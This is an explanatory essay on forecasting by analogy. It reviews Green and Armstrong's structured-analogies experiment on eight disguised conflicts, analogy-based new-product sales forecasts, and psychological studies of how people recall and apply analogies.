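# Forecasting by analogy in conflict and technology-diffusion research

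## What forecasting by analogy is and how its accuracy is measured

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how a new case will turn out from how similar past cases turned out. Researchers in two fields have measured how well it works. Conflict researchers ask experts to name past disputes that resemble a current one, then use the outcomes of those disputes to predict the new one. Researchers of technology diffusion, the spread of a new product through its market, use the sales curve of an older product to forecast sales of one that has no sales yet. The two fields measure accuracy differently, so comparing their results requires some definitions.

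### Target, analogy and unaided judgment

The target is the new case whose outcome somebody wants to forecast. An analogy is a past case, with a known outcome, that somebody judges similar to the target. That judgment may be poor, because two cases can look alike in ways that are unrelated to their outcomes.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, gave experts a disguised account of a real conflict, a pay dispute between nurses and a government-owned hospital company. The nurses wanted a 7% rise over one year. Management offered 5%, with no new contract for two years, and said it could afford no more. The nurses rejected the offer in a vote and went on strike for 16 hours one Sunday. Talks were about to resume on the Monday, and the experts had to choose among three outcomes: the nurses substantially get their demand, they substantially accept the offer, or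 the two sides compromise. Suppose an expert remembers an earlier pay dispute (invented here) in which a teachers' union also rejected a first offer, struck briefly and then settled halfway. The expert would use that outcome to forecast a compromise between the nurses and management.

The standard example in technology-diffusion research is satellite television. In 1992, before DIRECTV had any subscribers, Bass, Gordon and colleagues forecast how many households would sign up over five years (*DIRECTV*, 2001). According to *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013), the team asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. The team then took some of the numbers for the Bass model, an equation for how a new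 product spreads, from cable's history and others from a survey of what potential customers said they would buy.

The conflict studies usually compare forecasting by analogy with unaided judgment, in which people forecast without being given a method. Green and Armstrong's unaided experts read the same descriptions and lists of possible outcomes as the other participants, then picked one outcome. Unaided experts may still use analogies, because people think of past cases on their own, and some of these experts surely did. The comparison therefore tests whether a procedure for using analogies improves on what people do without one, which is a narrower question than whether the past is informative.

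### One case, several cases, or a class of cases

Past cases can enter a forecast in more than one way, and writers on the subject tend to call all of them "analogy".

A forecaster may rely on one close case, and the forecast is then that case's outcome. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its decision makers took the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and considered no others. Green and Armstrong cite this example from Stewart and Leschine, who objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The analogy in the satellite forecast also rested on one case.

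The forecaster may also collect several cases and rate each for its similarity to the target. Green and Armstrong reproduce a form that one expert filled in about a hostile bid by one telephone company for another. The expert listed a bank takeover (8 out of 10 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). When matched to the listed outcomes for the telephone bid, each case implied a different one. A forecaster who uses several cases therefore needs a rule for getting one forecast from them. The expert's form was part of a procedure called structured analogies, which uses the outcome of the highest-rated case. Here that was the bank takeover, which implied that the telephone bid would end in a takeover at or close to the original price.

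The remaining method is to count how often an outcome occurred in a comparison class, which is a set of past cases of one kind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team designing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months to produce a proposal. He then asked the one colleague with long experience of such projects how comparable teams had done. The colleague said that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. In this method, similarity decides only whether a case belongs to the class, and every case in the class counts equally. The result is a proportion, such as 40%, whereas a single analogy gives one definite outcome.

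The boundary between using analogies and using a frequency, or base rate, is not sharp. Green and Armstrong tell the curriculum story to illustrate the structured use of analogies, though the colleague produced a frequency. Other researchers keep the two apart. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, sorted the written reasoning of tournament forecasters into sixty patterns. One is "Analogies", and a separate one, "Statistical Reasoning", covers forming a comparison class and deriving a base rate from it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) also separates them, with one prompt on how a similar past event unfolded and another on starting from a base rate and adjusting it. Some papers, including *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which presents a test environment for forecasting programs, call the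 comparison class a "reference class".

Sales forecasters also use reference classes, but they calculate an average instead of a frequency. They take the mean of the published numbers for a whole product category, such as consumer electronics, rather than choosing one older product.

### Scoring a choice among outcomes

In the conflict studies, forecasters choose from a list of options. Their accuracy is the share of forecasts that were correct, and the simplest comparison is with chance, which is one divided by the number of options. The nurses case has three options, so chance is 33%. Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts had between three and six options each, and chance averaged 28%.

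Chance accuracy is a low standard because it assumes blind picking, and even a person who knows only how pay disputes usually end has some basis for choosing. It also depends on how the researchers wrote the list of outcomes, since splitting one outcome into two lowers chance accuracy without changing the dispute. Someone must also decide which option matches what happened, and real settlements do not always fit a list. Green and Armstrong asked five people who knew the outcomes to rate every option, and counted the option with the highest median rating as correct.

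They averaged the scores over conflicts, giving each conflict equal weight however many experts had answered it. Averaging matters because the result for a single conflict can be misleading. In the nurses' dispute, 73% of the 15 unaided forecasts were correct, against 57% of the 14 made with structured analogies, and a few different answers would have closed that gap. Over all eight conflicts, structured analogies did better.

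A forecast can also be a probability, such as the frequency of an outcome in a comparison class. The share of correct forecasts cannot measure accuracy here, because a forecast of 40% is neither right nor wrong. Forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If Kahneman's team had put the probability of giving up at 0.4, it would have scored 0.36 if it gave up and 0.16 if it finished. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Because some questions are much easier than others, Karvetski and colleagues subtract each forecaster's score from the crowd's score, using the median of the 11 forecasts made just before as the crowd's forecast. A positive difference means that the forecaster beat the crowd on that question.

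### Scoring a curve over time

A sales forecast gives one number for each year, and its accuracy depends on how far those numbers are from actual sales, since nobody expects them to match exactly. The obvious measure is the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average of each year's error, ignoring its sign, as a percentage of that year's actual sales.

For new products this goes wrong, because sales in the first years are tiny and a small miss becomes an enormous percentage. Goodwin and colleagues therefore divide by the product's average sales over its whole observed life:

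scaled percentage error = 100 × (average absolute gap between actual and forecast sales) ÷ (average annual sales)

An invented product sells 10,000 units in its first year, 100,000 in its second and 190,000 in its third. The forecast was 30,000, 100,000 and 170,000, so it was off by 20,000, 0 and 20,000 units. The ordinary measure gives errors of 200%, 0% and about 11%, which average 70%, nearly all of it from the first year. The scaled measure divides the average error of 13,333 units by average sales of 100,000 and gives 13%. Most people looking at the two curves would think 13% describes the forecast more fairly. But a company deciding how much to manufacture for the launch cares a great deal about the first year, and the scaled measure gives that year's error less weight.

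### Testing a forecast on data it has not used

Neither score means much if the forecaster already knew the outcome. An out-of-sample test checks a forecast against data that were not used to make it. When a curve is fitted to a product's sales, a close match to those same sales shows little more than that the curve is flexible.

Organisers of forecasting competitions enforce the separation by hiding data, usually the end of each series, according to *Forecasting*, a survey of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020). Goodwin and colleagues separated the data by date. They used sales up to 1995 of products launched before then as analogies, and forecast the sales of products launched afterwards, which gave them 210 yearly figures to check. The separation was incomplete because they took the market potential, the number of adopters at which the spread stops, from the target's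 own later sales. They acknowledge that this may overstate the accuracy of the forecasts.

Earlier studies had much less data for measuring accuracy. Bass, Gordon and colleagues made a forecast before launch and judged it "quite good" against subscriptions from 1994 to 1999, but this test covered one product and, by Goodwin and colleagues' count, five observations. Goodwin and colleagues also cite a study with two data points and another with none.

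Conflict researchers face a similar difficulty because most of the disputes they study have ended before the experiment begins. An expert who recognises a dispute is remembering its outcome rather than forecasting it. Green and Armstrong changed names and details where they thought it necessary, asked the experts whether they recognised the situation, and excluded the responses in the eight cases where someone had identified it correctly.

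### Error reduction, and why it needs an absolute figure beside it

To compare two methods, Green and Armstrong report how much of the error one of them removes. Error reduction is the fall in the error rate as a share of the error rate of the method compared against:

error reduction = (old error rate − new error rate) ÷ old error rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided judgment is right 40% of the time and a new method is right 55% of the time. The error rate falls from 60% to 45%, which is an error reduction of 25% (15 points out of 60). The same 15-point gain produces a larger error reduction when the initial error rate is lower. Going from 80% correct to 95% cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, a reduction of 75%. Error reduction is negative when forecasts are wrong more often than the baseline. All eight unaided forecasts of the telephone takeover were wrong, while choosing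 at random among the four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so the error reduction relative to chance is minus 33%.

The skill score is the percentage improvement in a probability forecast's Brier score over that of a naive baseline. Petropoulos and colleagues note that it is commonly used even though it is not "proper", meaning that it does not guarantee forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they actually believe.

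An error reduction doesn't measure how accurate the better method is. Across the eight conflicts, structured analogies were right 46% of the time and unaided experts 32%. That is an error reduction of 21%, but structured analogies were still wrong more often than right. In sales forecasting, Goodwin and colleagues found that borrowing numbers from several past products beat borrowing from one, with scaled errors of roughly 50% against 65% or more. Even the better forecast missed, in a typical year, by about half of the product's average annual sales. When the same researchers fitted the curve to the actual sales, the error was 13.7%, so the shape of the equation explains only a modest part of the forecast error.

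The absolute error can also mislead, because an error of 50% looks like failure to a reader who doesn't know how accurate the alternatives were. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study of 16 firms in which Tull found an average error of 49% in forecasts for new consumer products. Tull used the ordinary percentage error and Goodwin and colleagues used the scaled one, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but Tull's result suggests that errors of this size are common in new-product forecasts, whether or not they use analogies.

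## How people choose analogies when no procedure guides them

Green and Armstrong's unaided experts could think of past cases on their own, and political scientists and psychologists had already studied which cases people recall without a procedure. Much of this work distinguishes surface similarity, where two cases involve the same sort of people, places and objects, from structural similarity, where the same relations hold among their parts, especially cause and effect. For example, a strike by nurses at another hospital resembles the nurses' dispute on the surface, while a rent dispute might resemble it in structure if one party says it can afford no more and neither can easily walk away.

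Structural similarity should matter more to a forecaster than surface similarity, because outcomes depend on causes. But cases that look alike often have similar causes, as most pay disputes do, so choosing a case by surface similarity is not always a mistake.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's administration began the sustained bombing of North Vietnam and then sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) explains these choices by the past cases that officials had in mind, and treats three as the most important. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year they were at war with him. In Korea, the United States fought from 1950 to 1953 and repelled a communist invasion of the South, but China entered the war after American troops advanced towards its border. At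 Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces won the battle that ended French rule in Indochina.

The analogies with Munich and Korea both supported intervention because they made the fighting in Vietnam look like outside aggression that would be harder to stop later. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalation and used the French defeat to argue that the Americans could fail in the same way.

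Khong argues that analogies help leaders to define a situation, judge what is at stake and find a course of action. Leaders then use them to judge whether an option is likely to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Judging the chance of success in this way is forecasting by analogy. In 1965, US officials could infer from the Korean War that intervention in Vietnam would work, but also that attacking North Vietnam too hard might bring China in.

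The lesson officials drew from China's entry into the Korean War matters to Khong's dispute with people who think that leaders decide on other grounds and cite history afterwards to sell the decision. A wish to justify the Vietnam War could explain why officials mentioned Munich in speeches, but it does not so easily explain why they preferred gradual bombing to harsher options. The memory of Chinese intervention in Korea does explain that preference. Khong also draws on interviews with senior officials and on declassified documents, so his evidence goes beyond public speeches. His argument is good but not conclusive, because officials also have to persuade their colleagues in private, and a person could fear Chinese intervention without ever thinking of Korea.

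Khong uses cognitive psychology to explain why, in his view, policymakers often use analogies poorly. Korea and Vietnam were very alike on the surface, since each was an Asian country divided between a communist north and a US-backed south. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) contends that the wars had different causes, since major communist powers directed the Korean conflict while the Vietnamese one had indigenous roots. If so, officials who reasoned from Korea wrongly relied on a surface similarity rather than a causal one.

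All this provides little evidence of how often analogies mislead. Vietnam attracts scholars because the intervention failed, and Jeffrey Record's essay on the Munich and Vietnam analogies in American foreign policy also examines the downside of relying on them too much. A writer who starts from failures will find misleading analogies even if analogies help in most decisions. Even among the three cases used in 1965, one, Dien Bien Phu, suggested the eventual outcome. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to collect decisions without regard to how they turned out, record the case behind each one and count how often the implied forecast came true. Khong was instead trying to explain why the United States intervened.

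### Advice that changes with irrelevant details

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented international crisis and asked what the United States should do. The decision was the same in both versions of the crisis, but details with no bearing on it recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. In the Second World War version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the Vietnam version, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention.

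Because the crisis was invented, there is no way to tell which advice was better. But both versions contained the same relevant facts, so better information cannot explain why the advice differed. The sample was small, so the experiment is better evidence that such an effect exists than of its size.

Irrelevant comparisons also influenced people with experience. In two further studies, Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included such a comparison with a current professional in the same position.

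### Noticing a case and using it

Gilovich's reminders brought the wrong considerations to mind, but people can also fail to think of a useful case they already know. Psychologists have mostly studied this second failure with a single puzzle, in which a doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

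In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first had students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he splits his army into small groups that converge on the fortress along different roads. On the surface, the story has almost nothing in common with the medical problem, but its solution has the same structure.

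Students could use the story when the experimenters told them to. In the first experiment, all ten students given that instruction proposed the converging rays, while none of the ten who had read no story did. In the fourth experiment, students memorised the general's story between two unrelated ones, for what they thought was a memory test, and then received the tumour problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 given no hint, three solved it (20%), and their comments suggest that perhaps only one of them had used the story. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, so the students without a hint remembered it but did not notice that it applied.

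The gap between solution rates with and without a hint depends on the set-up. In a fifth experiment, with no unrelated stories before the problem, 43% of people solved it without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after one. Holyoak's later review, *Analogy*, puts the usual figures at 10% with no story, 20% with a story but no hint, and 75% after a hint. Pedone (2001) puts the rate without a hint at about 30%.

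Surface similarity strongly influences which cases people recall. Holyoak describes a 1987 experiment in which Keane gave people a story one to three days before the tumour problem. Of those given a story about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88% recalled it, compared with 12% of those given the story about the general. Once Keane had reminded them of the story, however, it made little difference which one they had been given, and about 86% of each group could solve the problem.

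Thinking of a case can also do harm. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them proposed cutting a path to the tumour or inserting a tube, although they had been told that an operation was impossible, compared with 43% of students in the other conditions. Students who had read about the converging army offered an average of 1.17 other ideas, compared with 2.12 among students who had read no story. The officials who considered only Milford Haven when they approved the Eastport refinery may have narrowed their thinking in a similar way.

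Gick and Holyoak warn against generalising from one problem and a handful of stories. Their result is also hard to apply to forecasting because the experimenters knew the right analogy and had planted it. Their hint told students that one of the three stories they had just memorised would be useful. Someone forecasting a strike has a lifetime of cases to search and does not know whether any of them will help, so the rise from 20% to 92% does not show how much a forecasting procedure would gain. Still, asking an expert to list past cases resembles the hint in that it prompts a deliberate search of memory, and demand-forecasting researchers later tested aids to recall.

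### What comparing two cases changes

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to make people notice the connection between a story and a new problem without a hint. Explaining a single story better did not work. According to Needham and Begg's (1991) summary of the results, students rarely applied the story's principle on their own, even when the experimenters had stated it outright or drawn a diagram of it.

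Students who compared two stories solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read only one. The first group read about the general and about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze at the same moment, then described how the stories were alike. The better their descriptions captured the common solution, the more likely they were to solve the problem. Gick and Holyoak concluded that comparison gives people a schema, a general description of a type of problem that leaves out details such as the soldiers and the buckets.

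These students had read two stories and compared them, so either the reading or the comparison could have been responsible. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated these two effects with 77 students in four groups of 19 or 20. In a second experiment, they added a delay and an unrelated task between the stories and the problem.

| What students did before the tumour problem | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
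|---|---|---|
| Compared two analogous stories | 47% | 68% |
| Read two analogous stories without comparing them | 16% | 74% |
| Compared one analogous story with an unrelated one | 16% | 53% |
| Read one analogous and one unrelated story without comparing them | 25% | 30% |
| Compared two analogous stories, then waited 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two analogous stories, then waited a week | 7% | 47% |

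Only the 47% in the first row is clearly above the roughly 10% who solve the problem without any story. After a hint, students who had only read two stories did as well as those who had compared them. So comparing the stories helped students notice the connection but did little to help them use it.

The benefit also disappeared after students had spent half an hour on a questionnaire for another study. Catrambone and Holyoak raised the rate of unprompted solutions after a week, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about the relevant features, and rewording the problem to stress what it shared with the stories. These results are discouraging for forecasters, who learned most of their cases years ago and in other settings.

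Forecasters cannot change how they first studied old cases, but they can compare cases now. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found in *Reviving inert knowledge* that a principle drawn from comparing cases helps people recall earlier events that share its structure. This is a reason to ask forecasters for several cases even if the forecast will use only one.

### Experts in their own field

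Most of these experiments used students working on unfamiliar material, and researchers who have observed professionals at work report different results. In *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, Kretz and Krawczyk (2014) recorded five meetings of an economics reading group, in which about a quarter of the members were faculty and the rest were graduate students. They counted 97 analogies in 427 minutes of discussion. Two coders agreed on the type of 88 analogies and classed 78% of those as structural, meaning that the things compared had no obvious surface resemblance. Kretz and Krawczyk also cite a study of management decisions in which the figure was 73%.

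These percentages are consistent with the 20% from the laboratory because the two kinds of study count different things. An experimenter knows that a useful case is available and counts how many people miss it. An observer at a meeting can record only the analogies people voice, not the better ones nobody thought of. The reading group could have missed four useful cases for each one it mentioned and still have scored 78%. Its members also used analogies mainly as examples or to create a mental picture, rather than to predict an outcome.

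Some evidence suggests that experts retrieve cases by structure more readily than novices do. *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices* (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021) first considers whether laboratory subjects rarely do so because they are unfamiliar with the material or uninterested in it. It cites an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which familiarity was evidently not enough. The experiment used popular films that participants had seen many times. They drew on the film in 70% of trials when a problem resembled the plot in both surface and structure, but in 15% when it shared only the structure.

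Goldwater and colleagues then tested the effect of expertise directly by asking people to complete sentences such as "A balloon floating is like ___ because ___". A balloon floats because it is less dense than the air around it, and the same principle underlies much of plate tectonics. Without prompting, expert geoscientists often answered with a case from geoscience that had the same cause. Nonscientists and scientists from other fields did so more often when the researchers asked for a causal match. When the explanation lay outside geoscience, the geoscientists needed prompting too.

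Experts therefore seem to have this advantage only in their own field. A specialist in labour relations might be good at finding analogies for the nurses' dispute but no better than anyone else at finding them for a hostile takeover. Conflict specialists may have a weaker advantage even within their field, because they probably lack causal principles as reliable as those geoscientists share. Neither the observational studies nor the experiments asked people to forecast a defined set of real cases and then scored the answers, so they cannot settle whether finding better analogies produces better forecasts.

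## The experiment on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong had little earlier work to build on when they tested whether analogies improve forecasts. In 2002, Schrodt had looked for evidence on how accurate analogies are in foreign policy and found none. Green and Armstrong's own search found only one relevant study, from 1994, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people to estimate how long a computer assignment would take them. People who estimated unaided were too optimistic. Those who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish before the time they had estimated.

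Green and Armstrong's 2007 article has the same main results as their 2004 working paper, which also breaks them down by conflict.

### The disputes and their possible outcomes

Five of the eight conflicts came from *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002). Green wanted real conflicts that involved a few decision makers with much at stake and that participants were unlikely to recognise. The other three also appear in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), which identifies the disguised parties. Each description was no more than two pages long.

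Three of the conflicts were workplace disputes. The nurses' dispute took place in New Zealand and ended in a compromise. In the 1982 football dispute, players in the US National Football League demanded 55% of the clubs' gross revenue. Experts had to say whether the players would strike and, if so, whether the strike would affect only preseason games, less than half of the regular season, or at least half of it. According to Green, the players struck for most of the regular season. The smallest dispute concerned one employee of a New Zealand students' association, who thought her new manager had set her pay grade too low. A mediation meeting could end with a new evaluation of her job, acceptance of the manager's pay bands, a decision to let a third party choose, or no agreement.

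Another three conflicts were commercial. The telephone takeover was Alltel's bid for CenturyTel in 2001, and Alltel eventually paid $1.65 billion for the mobile business alone. In the supermarket case, the appliance maker Philco offered in 1961 to sell its goods through a grocery chain, whose shoppers would use their grocery receipts to earn a discount on their instalments. The chain could accept the plan permanently, accept it as a short promotion, or refuse. The steel case came from a television documentary about British Steel, whose managers had to decide in 1975 whether to buy none, one or two plants that used a new technology. Their planners had just reported that these plants would make steel at a higher cost than conventional ones, but the managers bought two, as the government-appointed chairman wanted.

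Governments were parties to the last two conflicts. In the late 1960s, Dutch artists occupied the most valuable room of a museum because they wanted better terms from a state programme that bought their work for up to a year. This case had six options, ranging from indefinite support with easier entry to ending the programme. In the water dispute of 1975, Syria had built a dam on the Euphrates and reduced the flow into Iraq, and both countries had moved troops to the border. The options were that Iraq would bomb the dam, that Iraq would declare war, or that Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

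Some conflicts were disguised more thoroughly than others. Iraq and Syria became "Deltaland" and "Midistan", but the description of the football strike kept the league, the year and the names of the negotiators. An American expert could have remembered the strike, and a request for similar disputes might have brought it to mind. But only 18% of the unaided experts chose the right outcome for this conflict, which means few of them can have remembered it.

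Green says that researchers also compiled the option lists after the conflicts were over, except in the football and nurses' disputes. The five people who rated the options against the actual outcomes agreed only modestly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). In the grievance, nurses' and water disputes, most raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened, and one rater called the "compromise" option "wishy-washy".

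### Experts, students, game theorists and role-players

Green also tested other methods on the same eight conflicts, so their results can be compared with those for structured analogies. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Experts, unaided | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
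| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Personal grievance | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Supermarket plan | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Water dispute | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' dispute | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |
| Number of forecasts | | 354 | 106 | 101 | 97 | 105 |

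Unaided experts were confident, but they did barely better than students, and neither group did much better than chance. A blog post, *Elusive Conflict Experts*, quotes the abstract of Green and Armstrong's separate paper on the value of expertise, which compares the 106 expert forecasts with 169 from novices. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

For the same paper, Green and Armstrong asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way. Forecasts based on these frequencies were no more accurate than those from novices who picked the most likely decision. This is weak evidence against using comparison classes, because the novices guessed the frequencies instead of counting real cases.

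The game theorists' results surprised people more. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose, so it seems well suited to conflicts. Before giving talks on the research, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be, and told them that random guessing would be right 28% of the time. Their median estimate for game theorists was 50%. The 23 game theorists who took part were right 31% of the time.

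In simulated interaction, students took the roles of the parties and acted out their meeting, and their decision was the forecast. The same audiences had expected 40% of these forecasts to be correct, and 62% were. The most common decision among the role-plays of each conflict was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. Executives at a New Zealand electricity company also tried role-playing before the government split up the state generator in 1999, taking the parts of the competing companies' managers. The behaviour in the role-play was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it, but a manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened.

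These results started an argument among forecasting researchers. Green's first study covered six situations, in which game theorists were right 37% of the time and role-players 64%. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) argued that biases in the design favoured game theory, and that the figures were 28% and 61% in the situations where the parties actually interacted. (Green later dropped the sixth situation, a decision about a drug, because its description involved no interaction with other parties.) Other commentators suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the comments did not threaten his preference for role playing. He then added three new cases that matched the kinds of conflict game theorists had tried to forecast in their own research. Game theorists improved to 39% on those three, while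 simulated interaction scored 63%. Green concedes that the game theorists probably built no formal models, so his results concern what they predict from a description, which may not be the best that game theory can do.

Students with no special knowledge who used simulated interaction were right about twice as often as the unaided experts, so much of what happened in these disputes was predictable. *Elusive Conflict Experts* suggests that the experts may have done badly because conflicts are full of mixed strategies, in which a party chooses partly at random so that its opponent cannot anticipate it. If that were the main reason, no method could have done well.

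### The five steps

Green and Armstrong suspected that people who use analogies without a procedure stop looking once they find one that supports the forecast they already favour. They also thought that experts have useful information but process it unreliably. In their procedure, experts therefore supply and rate the analogous cases, and an administrator makes the forecast.

1. The administrator describes the target briefly and accurately, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts whose biases oppose each other. Where possible, the description includes a list of outcomes.
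2. The administrator selects experts who are likely to know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as he or she can, without considering yet how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule chosen beforehand. In the experiment the rule was to take the outcome implied by the expert's highest-rated analogy, and to settle ties by how much support the expert's analogies gave each outcome.

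Suppose, for an invented case, that a town council plans to close its library and residents have occupied the building. The council may close the library, keep it open for shorter hours, or drop the plan. One expert returns this form:

| Past case | How the expert knows it | Similarity | Implied outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents fight the closure of a school | Sat on the parents' committee | 7 | Council drops the plan |
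| Swimmers fight the closure of a pool | Newspaper | 5 | Shorter hours |
| Villagers fight the closure of a post office | Newspaper | 4 | Shorter hours |

The school has the highest rating, so the administrator forecasts that the council will drop the plan. The other two cases have no effect.

Green and Armstrong tried four rules that use all of an expert's analogies. In the library case, choosing the outcome with the most analogies would give shorter hours, by two to one, and so would choosing the outcome with the highest total rating, by nine to seven. The other two rules divide the forecast between outcomes. Dividing it in proportion to total ratings gives shorter hours 56%, while dividing it in proportion to average ratings gives only 39%, because the school's 7 is well above the average of 4.5 for the other two analogies. The choice of rule can therefore reverse a forecast based on the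 same information.

In the experiment, the four alternative rules were right 39% to 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule of using the single highest-rated analogy. Green and Armstrong chose that rule before testing its accuracy, so they did not select it for its results. Still, any of the alternatives would have roughly halved the gain over unaided experts.

The highest-rated case does not always imply the right outcome either. On the form about the telephone bid, the expert rated the bank takeover highest, but it implied the wrong outcome. The facility merger, which the expert rated lowest, correctly implied that only the mobile business would be sold.

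Experts usually did worse when they overruled their own analogies. After filling in the form, the experts also made their own forecasts, which amounts to the semi-structured version of the method. Of these 94 forecasts, 42% were correct. In 22 cases the expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of the expert's analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were correct. Applying the rule to the same experts' analogies produced correct forecasts 45% of the time.

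### How accurate the forecasts were

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, with an average gain of 14 points across all eight. Most of that gain came from two conflicts, the water dispute (42 points) and the football dispute (39 points). The gain in the other six averaged less than 5 points. In the telephone takeover, only one of the 12 forecasts made with structured analogies was correct.

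Green and Armstrong report a P value of 0.04 for the difference. Their test assumes that the two methods are equally good, so each conflict's difference could as easily have gone the other way. The eight differences can be kept or reversed in 256 ways, and 11 of these (4.3%) produce an average gain at least as large as the real one. The test is one-sided, so it counts only results in favour of structured analogies. Including equally large results in favour of the other method would double the P value to about 0.09.

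The reported results from both versions of the study include no confidence interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the eight differences. Treating the conflicts as a random sample gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 30.

Green and Armstrong then examined when the method worked best. They counted an expert as having direct experience of an analogy if the expert, or someone close to them such as a spouse, had been involved in it.

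| Which forecasts | Correct | Number of forecasts | Error reduction against unaided experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All structured analogies | 46% | 97 | 21% |
| Expert gave one analogy | 38% | 53 | 9% |
| Expert gave two or more | 56% | 44 | 35% |
| Indirect knowledge of the analogy used | 37% | 45 | 7% |
| Direct experience of the analogy used | 49% | 50 | 25% |
| Two or more analogies, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 | 41% |
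| All others that could be classified | 39% | 72 | 10% |

The invented library expert has three analogies and sat on the committee in the closest one, so they would belong to the group whose forecasts were right only 60% of the time.

Experts with more experience did not forecast more accurately. Those with at least five years in conflict management reduced error by 21% relative to chance, compared with 26% for those with less. Experts who gave high ratings to their own experience of similar conflicts reduced error by 16%, compared with 31% for those who gave lower ratings.

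Collaboration made no difference either. Experts who worked alone were right 44% of the time (75 forecasts), and those who collaborated were right 42% of the time (22 forecasts). Both averages are below 46% because each conflict counts equally. The collaborators had a median of 14 years' experience, compared with 5 for those who worked alone, and took 45 minutes instead of 30. Green and Armstrong conclude that experts should work alone, which saves time. But they let the participants decide how to collaborate and did not record how they did it, so the result is weak evidence about organised methods of group forecasting.

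### Whether the procedure caused the improvement

Green and Armstrong did not assign their experts to methods at random. They first sent equal numbers of appeals for each method, but relatively few people returned the longer questionnaires, so most later appeals asked for structured analogies with collaboration, and some of these went to different mailing lists. Only about 1.3% of the people on the lists took part, and those willing to complete the longer form may have been more interested or better informed. Green and Armstrong say that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted experts, not a representative sample, but it would have made the two groups of experts comparable even if neither was representative.

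Another difficulty is that 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts came from experts whom Green and Armstrong had asked for analogies but who could not think of any. Green and Armstrong reply that these experts were somewhat more accurate than the other unaided experts, so including them favoured unaided judgment. That defence seems fair over all eight conflicts. In the telephone and water disputes, however, all the unaided forecasts came from experts who could not think of an analogy. For those two disputes, the experiment compares experts who knew of a similar case with experts who did not, and structured analogies gained most in the water dispute.

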